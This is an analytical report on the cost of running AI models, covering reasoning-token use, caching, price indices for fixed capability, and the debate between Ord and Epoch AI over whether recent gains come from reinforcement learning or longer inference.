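The last two rows compare OpenAI's models at or near their highest effort. In both, the newer model scored higher with fewer tokens, so a higher score at the frontier doesn't always require longer reasoning.

One developer's model can use far more tokens than another's for the same result. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on the Intelligence Index, but Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable used 78,000. Less than a year earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had used fewer tokens than OpenAI's and Google's models. It used 48 million to run the whole index, compared with 81 million for GPT-5.1 and 92 million for Gemini 3 Pro.

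These numbers don't form a single series from 2025 to late 2026, because Artificial Analysis changes the index. For instance, Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the June 2026 edition, and its successor scored 53 in September. The count of output tokens per task is also an average across the whole index, whose tasks range from short questions to long projects.

A model may also use fewer tokens because it does less of the work. On GDPval-AA, which tests models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. Its Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, was about 45 points below Sol's. Astra may have stopped too early on some tasks, though turn counts alone aren't enough to confirm this.

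Developers have a commercial reason to keep token counts down. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI Compete For More Cost-Efficient AI Models* describes businesses questioning their AI bills in 2026, after some had urged employees to use as much AI as possible. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 completes more work with significantly fewer tokens, and SpaceXAI advertised Grok 4.5 as twice as token-efficient as comparable models. These claims mean little unless the score and effort setting are also given.

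### Different models, and repeated runs of the same model

Models released around the same time can differ as much in token use as successive generations do. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. The open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens on the same questions, and up to 10 times as many on simple factual questions.

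A model with a low price per token can therefore be expensive to use. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on 12 sets of tasks, including mathematics, science questions, programming and agent work. They added each model's input and output prices to get its listed price, then compared the models in pairs. In 32% of the comparisons, the model with the lower listed price cost more in total. Gemini 3 Flash's listed price was 80% lower than GPT-5.4's, but it cost 38% more across all the tasks.

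Most of this came from differences in thinking tokens and in the number of turns an agent took. On the same query, one model might use ten times as many thinking tokens as another. In an earlier version of the study, GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens on one AIME problem and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749, and both got the right answer. Over all the tasks in that version, Gemini 3 Flash used 208 million thinking tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 used 24 million. When Chen and colleagues set the cost of thinking tokens to zero, the number of reversals fell by 70%.

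The study compares the cost of running the same tasks without holding the score fixed, so a model that cost more may also have solved more. In its largest reversal, on a test of general knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 despite a lower listed price, but the researchers had left Haiku's thinking mode off. The largest reversal they report in which both models had thinking mode on is a factor of 6.2.

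Token use also varies when the same model repeats the same task. Chen and colleagues gave three models the same AIME problems six times each. The longest run used 2.6 times as many thinking tokens as the shortest on average, and 9.7 times as many in the most extreme case. For programming agents, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found differences of up to 30 times between runs in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, but on average the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a spread of only 1.34 times when a programming agent repeats a task with an identical description.

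The extreme figures matter to a customer paying for a single task, but much less for comparing generations, because random variation largely cancels out over many problems. In Chen and colleagues' repeated runs, the typical deviation was 29% of the average for a problem. Over 60 problems of similar length, that would leave an uncertainty of about 4% in the total. The fall on FrontierMath is far too large to be noise of this kind.

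### Agents and the cost of re-reading

In 2026, press reports said that agentic coding, in which an AI agent works on software by itself, uses 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat. Quartz attributed the finding to Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. It comes from the study by Bai and colleagues at Stanford, the University of Michigan and several other institutions. They ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. An average task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code and 3,500 times as many as a single question about code.

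Repairing a fault in a real software project takes much more reading than answering a question about a piece of code, so the figures don't mean that agents are a thousand times less efficient. They do show how much token use can grow when customers move from chat to agents. Token use also depends heavily on the job. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on general tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 used 114,000 tokens per run and Gemini 3.1 Pro used 227,000. In Bai and colleagues' tests, the most expensive repair used about 7 million more tokens than the cheapest.

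Most of these tokens are input from the growing history that the model processes again on every turn. Suppose a job takes 100 turns, and each turn adds 2,000 tokens of reasoning, commands and results. The model processes 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,000 on the second and 200,000 on the last. The total is

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,000 × 5,050 = 10.1 million tokens

The full session record is only 200,000 tokens long, so the model has processed each token about 50 times on average. Doubling the session to 200 turns would roughly quadruple the total, to 40.2 million. This pattern is quadratic, although Bai and colleagues call the growth of input exponential.

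Cutting the number of turns therefore reduces input tokens more than proportionally. If every turn added the same amount of text, an agent that took 60 turns would process about six times as many input tokens as one that took 24. The difference in input tokens between Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on GDPval-AA could be that large, although their turns probably differ in length.

Providers avoid most of the repeated work by caching, which means storing the results of processing earlier text and reusing them on the next turn. In the example, the chips then run only the 200,000 new tokens through the model instead of 10.1 million. They still have to relate each new token to all the stored ones, and the stored results take up memory. But caching removes most of the arithmetic for the other 9.9 million tokens, so the raw token count of an agent's session greatly overstates the computation it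 needs.

The bill falls by less than the computation. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra's price as $10 per million input tokens, with a 90% discount for reading from the cache and a 25% premium for writing to it. At these prices, the input for the 100 turns would cost:

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without caching | 10.1 million | $10.00 | $101.00 |
| With caching: new text | 0.2 million | $12.50 | $2.50 |
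| With caching: stored text | 9.9 million | $1.00 | $9.90 |

Caching reduces the input cost from $101 to $12.40, and reading the cached text accounts for 80% of what remains. Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in real sessions where Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired software. Cache reads were the largest part of the cost in every phase, even though each output token cost far more. Caching also doesn't remove the quadratic growth in cost. With 200 turns, the cached input would cost $44.80, 3.6 times as much as with 100.

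Cached text expires. Bai and colleagues used Anthropic's price for text stored for five minutes. If an agent waits longer than that for software tests to finish, the provider may need to process the whole history again. At Astra's prices, with 198,000 tokens of history, this would add about $2.30 to a single turn.

Total token use is a poor guide to cost because cached and new tokens have very different prices. On the Coding Agent Index, GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol, but every type of token cost 2.5 times as much. With the same mix of tokens, each task would have cost 17% less than with Sol. Instead, each task cost about 15% more, presumably because a larger share of Astra's tokens were new input or output.

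Caching also affects which ways of cutting tokens save money. An agent's software can delete old reasoning from the history so the model has less to process on each turn. *Think or Remember* (2026) tested this by running agents from the same point with their earlier reasoning either kept or dropped. Dropping it was cheaper when the provider cached nothing, but more expensive when the provider cached everything, including the text the model had written, because agents without their earlier reasoning generated more new text.

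Dropping the reasoning also had varied effects on results. In ScienceWorld, a simulated environment for science tasks, it raised costs to 1.7 to 1.9 times as much for three of four Qwen models, with no clear change in success. The open model gpt-oss-20b solved 20 of 88 tasks with the reasoning dropped and 3 with it kept. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles, dropping the reasoning may have saved some money, but the share of fully correct answers fell by 9 to 23 percentage points across all four models tested.

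Longer sessions don't necessarily produce better work. Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. Models also kept working on tasks they couldn't solve. Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens per task on the 100 tasks that all eight models failed than on the tasks that all eight solved, while for GPT-5 the difference was less than 500,000. A newer model could therefore use fewer tokens per session just by stopping sooner on tasks it can't complete.

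## Is the cost of a task rising or falling?

The cost of reaching a given score (the fixed-capability cost) is falling, while the cost of running the best model (the frontier cost) has been rising. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measured both trends in the same data. Between April 2024 and November 2025, reaching a given score became roughly 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, while reaching the record score became 3 to 18 times more expensive.

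If this year's best model costs $1 per question, then at those rates another model will match it next year for 10 to 20 cents, and next year's best model will cost $3 to $18.

### Measuring both trends in the same data

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of each benchmark run by multiplying the model's price per token by the number of tokens it used, including any used for long reasoning. They took the prices from Internet Archive copies of Artificial Analysis's web pages, always choosing the cheapest provider, and the token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark runs.

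They did this for GPQA Diamond, a practice version of the AIME and SWE-bench Verified, and then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here t is time in years, and logit(score) = ln(score / (1 − score)). The logit stretches the scale near its ends, so going from 90% to 95% counts as much as going from 50% to 68%. The coefficient of interest is β₂, the yearly change in the logarithm of cost at a fixed score.

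The main results include only models for which no earlier model had both a better score and a lower cost. The table compares these results with those for all models.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost, models that improved | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME (practice version) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
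| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

The evidence is much better for exam questions than for software work. The main SWE-bench estimate comes from 13 observations, and its interval includes a rise in cost. The selection of models also makes the estimated fall steeper. A late model that is expensive for its score drops out of the main sample, but an equally expensive early model stays in because nothing before it was better. Gundlach and colleagues prefer this sample because a customer who wants to save money would not buy the excluded models.

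The cost also fell much faster for high scores. The cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range.

The frontier cost estimates use only the model that held the record at each date. This left seven observations for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other benchmarks, which helps explain why the estimates range from 3-fold to 18-fold a year. The frontier cost can also jump when the record changes hands. If one model scores 88% for $10 and the next scores 89% for $100, the frontier cost rises tenfold for a gain of one percentage point. The 19 months also include the arrival of reasoning models, which was a one-time change. An 18-fold rise each year would multiply costs by almost 6,000 in three years, and there are too few data to support such a forecast.

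Cost per task may be rising more slowly among more recent flagships. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis's cost per task on its Intelligence Index was $3.14 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $3.69 for its successor about three months later, an increase of 18%. Four such increases in a year would nearly double the cost, which is less than the lowest of the 2024–25 rates. GPT-6 Astra's cost per coding task was about 15% above its predecessor's. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, but neither pair fits an 18-fold annual rise.

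The last few points are still expensive. In the same comparison, Fable 5.1 scored 66 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61. The ratios in Tom's Hardware imply that Sol cost a little over $1 per task, so Fable cost about 3.5 times as much for five more points.

### Hardware, algorithms and competition

The price of reaching a given score can fall because models need less computation, because computation gets cheaper, or because sellers accept lower profits. To separate these causes, Gundlach and colleagues first looked at open-weight models. Any company with suitable chips can offer such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The researchers then divided the fall in open-weight prices by the yearly improvement in chip prices, and attributed the rest to algorithms. Their "algorithms" category includes better training data, mixture-of-experts designs and distillation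 (training a small model to imitate a larger one).

The factors below multiply to give the total. The competition row is the total divided by the fall for open-weight models.

| Source of the yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Hardware prices | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The estimates of algorithmic progress are similar on the two benchmarks, at a little over threefold a year. Nearly all of the difference between the benchmarks is in the competition row, which relies on the assumption that closed and open models made the same technical progress. If closed models improved faster at mathematics, some of the 2.5 should be counted as algorithmic progress instead.

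The hardware figure is slightly uncertain too. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30% a year, which means performance per dollar rises by a factor of 1.4. But the title of the Epoch AI analysis they cite refers to a 30% yearly gain in performance per dollar, a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the algorithms row to about 3.5.

The choice of sample makes a bigger difference. Across all open-weight models, including those that didn't improve on earlier ones, the cost of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, and no algorithmic gain remains after adjusting for hardware. The threefold figure therefore describes only the best open models at each price.

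Epoch AI lists speculative decoding and sparse attention among the software improvements behind the trend. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together instead of generating them one by one. Sparse attention relates each new token to only some of the earlier ones.

Distillation may have a limit. Epoch AI expects that below some number of parameters, a model is too small to be a capable general agent, however well its developer trains it. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Some of the measured fall in cost could therefore come from small models that match a larger model's test score but can't replace it in practical work.

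### The cheapest route to a given score

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a longer study of fixed-capability cost, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, with Luke Emberson, 2026). It estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, 0.53⁴ = 7.9% of the original cost remains after four quarters, about a 13-fold fall each year.

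Roodman and Emberson found the cheapest way to reach each score at each date, comparing models, reasoning efforts and token budgets. Their cost figures reflect both the number of tokens a model used and the price of those tokens. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news article, lists the study's five benchmarks: the practice AIME, the first three tiers of FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, and two sets of game problems (Chess Puzzles and Mystery Game Puzzles). Costs fell by 50% to 52% a quarter in mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) and by 39% to 43% a quarter in the games (7- to 9-fold a year).

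OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from the first half of 2025, scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question, about 725 times less. (The score is adjusted for guessing. Random answers to the four-option questions would be right 25% of the time, so a score of 75% corresponds to 25 + 0.75 × 75 = 81.25% correct answers.) The cost fell about 80-fold a year, far above the study's average, so this example shouldn't be taken as typical.

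The cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell fastest when a model had just reached that score for the first time. Averaged over the five benchmarks, it fell by 66% a quarter at first but by only 32% a quarter two years later, which is equivalent to about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. The pattern appeared in three of the five benchmarks. Roodman and Emberson suggest, without testing it, that the first developer to reach a level can briefly charge a premium until competitors arrive.

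Even the slower rate of decline is much faster than in other technologies. Pplware reports that prices fell by an average factor of 1.84 per year for DNA sequencing from 2001 to 2025 and 1.51 per year for computing from 1940 to 2001. However, those are market prices for fairly uniform products, and a GPQA score is not a product with a market price.

The 13-fold estimate also assumes that customers switch models whenever a cheaper one appears. Most don't, so they save less. All five benchmarks have questions with definite answers, and developers may have trained their models specifically for such tests. The series is also short, and according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, the AI prices before 2023 were extrapolated from the later trend and from other research.

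### An index of all the models on sale

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reached a much lower rate by studying the whole market for text and code models instead of its cheapest options. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. For quality, Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single capability estimate for each of 782 models, and 500 models had both a price and an estimate. The index comes from the equation

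log(price per token) = α + β × capability + δ(month)

where β is the premium that customers pay for a more capable model at a given time, and δ is the price level in each month for a model of constant capability. Economists call this a hedonic index and use the same approach for computers, where this year's machine is never quite the same product as last year's.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the average posted price rose slightly, by 0.07 a year in logarithms. But the models on sale became much more capable over the same months. At the premium that customers were paying for capability, this improvement was worth 0.58 a year. The quality-adjusted change is therefore

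0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51 a year

Since e^−0.51 is 0.60, prices fell by about 40% a year at constant capability. The 95% interval runs from 10% to 59%.

An index that follows only the prices of existing models falls by just 7% a year, because developers seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price. The index that includes new models therefore fell in steps. Half of its decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano entered the data. It didn't fall from January to July 2026.

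Zhu also examined whether contamination had distorted the capability scale. A model's training data sometimes include a test's questions, so the model scores above its real ability. The scale depends on ten benchmarks that connect older models with newer ones. Zhu could test nine of them, and six showed signs of working differently for models from different years. Contamination would produce this pattern, but other differences between those models could too.

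Removing the six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of the models (the correlation between the old order and the new was 0.998), but it did change the distances between them, which the index depends on. With all ten benchmarks, the yearly fall was 40% to 59%, depending on how Zhu handled measurement error in the capability estimates. Without the six, it was 29% to 32%, and two of the three intervals included zero.

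These figures are all per token. To estimate the price per completed task, Zhu multiplied each model's price per token by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The result depended on the method used: the logarithm of the index fell by 0.48 a year in one version and rose by 0.31 and 0.79 in two others. All three uncertainty intervals include zero, and Zhu withdrew the per-task result of an earlier version of the paper.

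The main weakness is the token counts. Artificial Analysis measured them once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. A 13-fold yearly fall (2.56 in natural logarithms) is outside all three intervals, but this doesn't refute Roodman and Emberson's study. Zhu's per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models that offered the cheapest route in that study, so the two results mostly concern different models.

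### Why the estimates differ

The table puts the estimates for a given level of capability into the same units.

| Estimate | Cost measured | Period | Yearly fall | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | benchmark run, GPQA Diamond | Apr 2024 – Nov 2025 | 5.3-fold | 5 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | benchmark run, AIME | Apr 2024 – Nov 2025 | 11.7-fold | 3.4 months |
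| Roodman | cheapest route to a score, five benchmarks | since 2023 | 13-fold | 3.2 months |
| Zhu | posted price per token, models on sale | Jan 2025 – July 2026 | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

Whether the cost of a task appears to fall, and by how much, depends on how it is measured. Suppose that in January the only model on sale solves a certain task for $10. In December it still costs $10, but a new model solves the same task for $1. The lowest available price has fallen tenfold, while the price of using the original model hasn't changed. An index that gives the two models equal weight uses the geometric mean of their prices, $3.16, and shows roughly a threefold fall.

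For a customer who can switch models freely, the relevant cost is that of the cheapest route. For the market as a whole, the answer depends on how many customers switch, and the little evidence available suggests that many did. Zhu analyzed 2025 usage data for 56 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Their quality-adjusted price per token fell about 7-fold over a year when all models were weighted equally, and about 21-fold when each was weighted by its share of the tokens. The data cover only one marketplace in one year, and its customers can change models more easily than a company that has built its software around one developer.

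The gap remains even when only the cheapest models are counted. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above two fixed levels of capability, which fell only 1.6-fold and 2.3-fold a year. One reason is that the price per token doesn't include savings from shorter reasoning. Another is that the levels were already easy to reach. In January 2025, 14 models were above the lower level and 7 were above the higher one, so the steep early fall that Roodman and Emberson describe may have been over. The slow 1.7-fold decline in Gundlach and colleagues' lowest score range fits this explanation.

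The answer also depends on the period measured. Many of the largest reported price drops come from the first years of commercial language models and cover only the price per token. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of matching the performance of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. An earlier study by Epoch AI found yearly falls of 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the benchmark and the score. Epoch AI now regards that study as poor evidence for this question because it ignores reasoning models' longer outputs and is unusually vulnerable to contamination.

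How long a new capability stays expensive depends heavily on how fast its cost falls. Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can do a complex programming task for $50,000 when it first appears. If the cost falls tenfold a year, the same work costs $500 after two years. At fivefold a year it costs $2,000, and at Zhu's rate of 40% a year it still costs $18,000. The estimates of 5- to 13-fold are the better guide to what a flexible buyer pays for an exam-type task, since they count tokens and allow the buyer to switch. For long software jobs, the evidence doesn't yet support any particular rate.

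### From o3 to ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI benchmarks, from the non-profit ARC Prize, show both trends. The first two versions consist of puzzles meant to measure how well a system handles problems it hasn't seen before. ARC Prize treats efficiency as part of intelligence, so its *Leaderboard* plots each model's score against its cost per task.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 attempted the first version of the benchmark at a high-compute setting. Gundlach and colleagues, citing a post by its creator, François Chollet, put the cost at about $3,000 per task. This is best read as an estimate of what the computation was worth, since o3 was not yet on sale and had no list price.

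By mid-2026, a model could solve the same kind of puzzle cheaply. The newsletter writer Alberto reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on each of the first two versions at a "negligible" cost per task. He gave no amount, but even $3 per task would be a thousandfold fall in under two years.

Meanwhile, ARC Prize had introduced a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar interactive games whose rules it has to work out by playing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Then, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a run that cost $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The best available result on a hard new test can therefore still be expensive, even when earlier tests cost almost nothing. The $26,000 total isn't comparable with o3's cost per puzzle, because a game requires a long series of actions.

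### Price and computation

The number of AI workers that a fixed set of chips can run depends on how much computation each task takes, which prices measure only indirectly. Suppose a developer charges $1.00 for a task that uses 20 cents of chip time. A year later, competition has cut the price to 25 cents, and better software has cut the chip time to 10 cents. The price has fallen fourfold, but the same chips can do only twice as many tasks.

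If new capabilities do carry a temporary premium, as Roodman and Emberson suggest, part of the steep fall in price just after a record would come from shrinking profits. Developers also need to recover training costs from customers, on top of the cost of chip time. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites a separate Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training frontier models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

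Some prices are too low to reflect costs. Gundlach and colleagues left out models listed at zero dollars, which they believe were mostly promotional offers. Zhu found one model with three prices at its release, including a launch discount from its developer. Large customers may also get undisclosed discounts, so the average price paid could be falling faster or slower than the posted one.

Prices can also rise when demand grows faster than the supply of chips, because providers can then charge more for the same computation. A price index would show this as an increase in the cost of the task. Tom's Hardware reports that token use grew more than 25-fold in the year to September 2026.

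Cheaper hardware and stronger competition lower the price of a task, but they don't help a company get more work out of chips it already owns. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 5- to 12-fold yearly fall in price for exam questions, but only the threefold part due to algorithms would increase the number of tasks that a fixed set of chips can do.

The correction makes the trend in frontier cost steeper. If chips get 1.4 times cheaper each year and profit margins stay the same, a rise of 3- to 18-fold a year in dollars means a rise of about 4- to 26-fold in computation. This estimate is only as reliable as the five to seven observations behind it, and it would be lower if the premium for the best model were growing.

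## Do recent gains come from better training or from spending more on each task?

Both contribute, but the balance seems to have shifted toward training. The first reasoning models owed most of their advantage to longer output. On the few benchmarks that allow a comparison, 2026 models made most of their gains without spending more on each task.

A developer pays for better training once but pays for longer reasoning on every task. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord guesses that the first reasoning models cost only about 1% more to train than the models they came from. But reaching their best scores could take 30 times as many tokens per task, so the same computing power would complete only a thirtieth as many tasks.

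### Splitting the gain of an early reasoning model

In October 2025, Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* tried to separate the two sources of improvement. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed Anthropic had used as its starting point. The method has three steps:

1. Plot Sonnet 3.7's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote. The points lie close to a straight line.
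2. Read off the line what Sonnet 3.7 would score with only as many tokens as the older model used. The difference between that score and the older model's actual score is the gain from training.
3. Count the rest of the improvement, further up the line, as the gain from longer output.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal token use | Gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
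| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| AIME (practice version) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longer output took about 30 times as many tokens on MATH and more than 10 times as many on GPQA Diamond.

Ord took his data from Anson Ho and Arden Berg, who had reached a more even split in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. Their central estimate was that the older model would have needed about 10 times as much computation in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, to match the reasoning model's score. They attributed roughly half of this effect to training and half to longer thinking. To isolate the effect of training, they used Sonnet 3.7 with its thinking mode off, but it still wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older model. Ord counts the effect of that extra text as a gain from longer output, which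 explains part of the disagreement. The two splits also use different units, so they would not match exactly anyway.

Ord's result depends on one pair of models and a guess about how they are related. If Anthropic also improved the starting model before the reasoning training, even less of the gain came from reinforcement learning (RL). Fitting a straight line is also a problem, because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. Ord tried S-shaped curves on the practice AIME, where these limits matter most, and longer output still accounted for much more of the gain.

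The percentages also depend on how one divides credit between training and tokens. Sonnet 3.7 could make good use of 30 times as many tokens because of its training, so most of the gain needed both. How one divides the credit doesn't affect the number of AI workers, because the tokens use chip time on every task either way.

### The two panels of OpenAI's o1 chart

Ord's split covers the step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. To estimate what further RL would add, he used the two charts in OpenAI's o1 announcement, one for RL compute and one for compute at run time. Each chart covers roughly a hundredfold increase in compute.

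- With 100 times more inference, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. This is 60 points, or 30 for each tenfold step.
- With 100 times more RL, it rose from about 33% to 66%. This is 33 points, or 16.5 for each tenfold step.

The RL line is about half as steep, so RL needs about twice as many tenfold steps for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% takes two steps with inference and four with RL:

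inference: 10² = 100 times more

RL: 10⁴ = 10,000 times more

Small differences in the slopes change the result a lot. The rounded scores above give 60 / 16.5 = 3.6 tenfold steps, or about 4,300 times more RL. Ord gets 10,000 by treating the inference line as exactly twice as steep as the RL line. On the same assumption, ten times more RL has the same effect as about three times (√10) more inference.

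He checked this against OpenAI's later models. On a training curve for o1 and o3, the score on another version of the AIME rises from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold steps, or 15.5 points per step. o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1 and matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. But Ho and Berg thought OpenAI might have built o3 on a newer base model, in which case RL would not account for all of the reduction in tokens.

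GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two benchmarks. Ord says this would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning (RL) compute. But OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's RL compute, so the comparison can't confirm that a tenfold increase cuts token use to about a third.

A threefold saving in tokens on every task is a very good return if the extra RL is cheap. In Ord's example, RL grows tenfold from 1% to 10% of the computation used for pre-training, which raises the total training bill by only about 9%. The saving becomes expensive once RL uses as much computation as pre-training. Another tenfold increase then multiplies the total by

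(1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5

A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached this point in July 2025. Ord thought the other leading developers were not far behind.

He also estimated how much more RL it would take to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each jump took about 100 times more pre-training. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggested that matching a hundredfold increase in training takes about 1,000 times more inference, which is three tenfold steps. If RL needs twice as many tenfold steps as inference, it would need six, or 1,000,000 times more RL. This estimate combines two uncertain conversion rates and goes far beyond the four tenfold steps in the data, so it is much weaker evidence than the comparison within the o1 chart.

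Ord concluded that most further gains from RL would require orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens. He became slightly less pessimistic about the near term between two versions of *How Well Does RL Scale?*. The October 2025 web version allowed for one more jump in reasoning ability from 10 times more RL, and the November version allowed for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more. He later predicted in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum that developers would return partly to pre-training and end up combining all three methods.

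### Epoch AI's objections

Jean-Stanislas Denain replied for Epoch AI in February 2026. He discussed the falling cost of a fixed level of capability and questioned the RL estimate, which relies on slopes drawn through a few points on charts with unnumbered horizontal axes. He added that such trends often depend on details outsiders can't see.

Ord found a version of the o1 chart marked with relative amounts of computation, which confirmed that both axes cover a hundredfold range. The absolute amounts are still unknown, but the larger problem is that most of the evidence still comes from one developer's results on one mathematics exam.

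Denain's more important objection is that the slope for RL isn't fixed. He cites an experiment in which a newer training method, ScaleRL, had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. The effect on Ord's figure would be large:

| RL slope compared with o1 | RL needed to match 100 times more inference |
|---|---|
| the same | 10,000 times more |
| 1.5 times as steep | about 460 times more |
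| twice as steep | 100 times more |

The experiment used far less computation than o1 and o3 did, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's slope has doubled. Denain suspects the slope has improved, because OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was a small part of training costs, and developers have since built better and more varied training tasks. That is plausible, but he gives no measurements from a leading developer.

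The ScaleRL study is Khatri and colleagues' *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve to each training run, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) writes as

r(C) = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here r(C) is the success rate after C units of RL compute, r₀ is the rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B controls how sharply the curve rises. With compute on a logarithmic axis, the slope in the middle of the curve is proportional to B × (A − r₀), so a method's curve can be steeper because the method learns faster or because it has a higher ceiling.

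This curve supports Denain because a better method can change its slope. The starting model also matters, since with a sixth of the RL computation, a large mixture-of-experts model surpassed a model with 8 billion parameters. But the curve also supports Ord because it flattens near its ceiling, so a developer that keeps adding RL to the same model and tasks will eventually do worse than his straight line predicts.

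The slope could be shallow partly because answers grew longer during training. As the token trends showed, this happened with DeepSeek's R1-Zero, and it meant that later training steps took more computation. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, ten times as many steps take 100 times as much computation. A score that rises with the logarithm of the number of steps would then have half the slope when plotted against computation on a log scale. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether this happened with o1, but if it did, keeping answers short during training would produce larger gains from the same amount of RL computation.

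Denain agrees that when a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, adding inference often seems more efficient than adding RL. He suggests that Ord may underrate inference, because the estimates mostly leave out methods such as sampling many answers and keeping the best. He also accepts that the gains from RL come largely with longer outputs, which can be costly in the short run. But he disputes the 10,000-fold figure and the idea that the costs persist.

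### Tasks that extra attempts could not solve

Trading RL for inference only makes sense on tasks that more inference could have solved. For tasks it could not have solved, Denain cites an example from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two smaller open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, with RL on mathematics. They compared the trained models with the originals, giving each up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, RL raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. For these extra problems, a thousand attempts with the original model would not have replaced RL.

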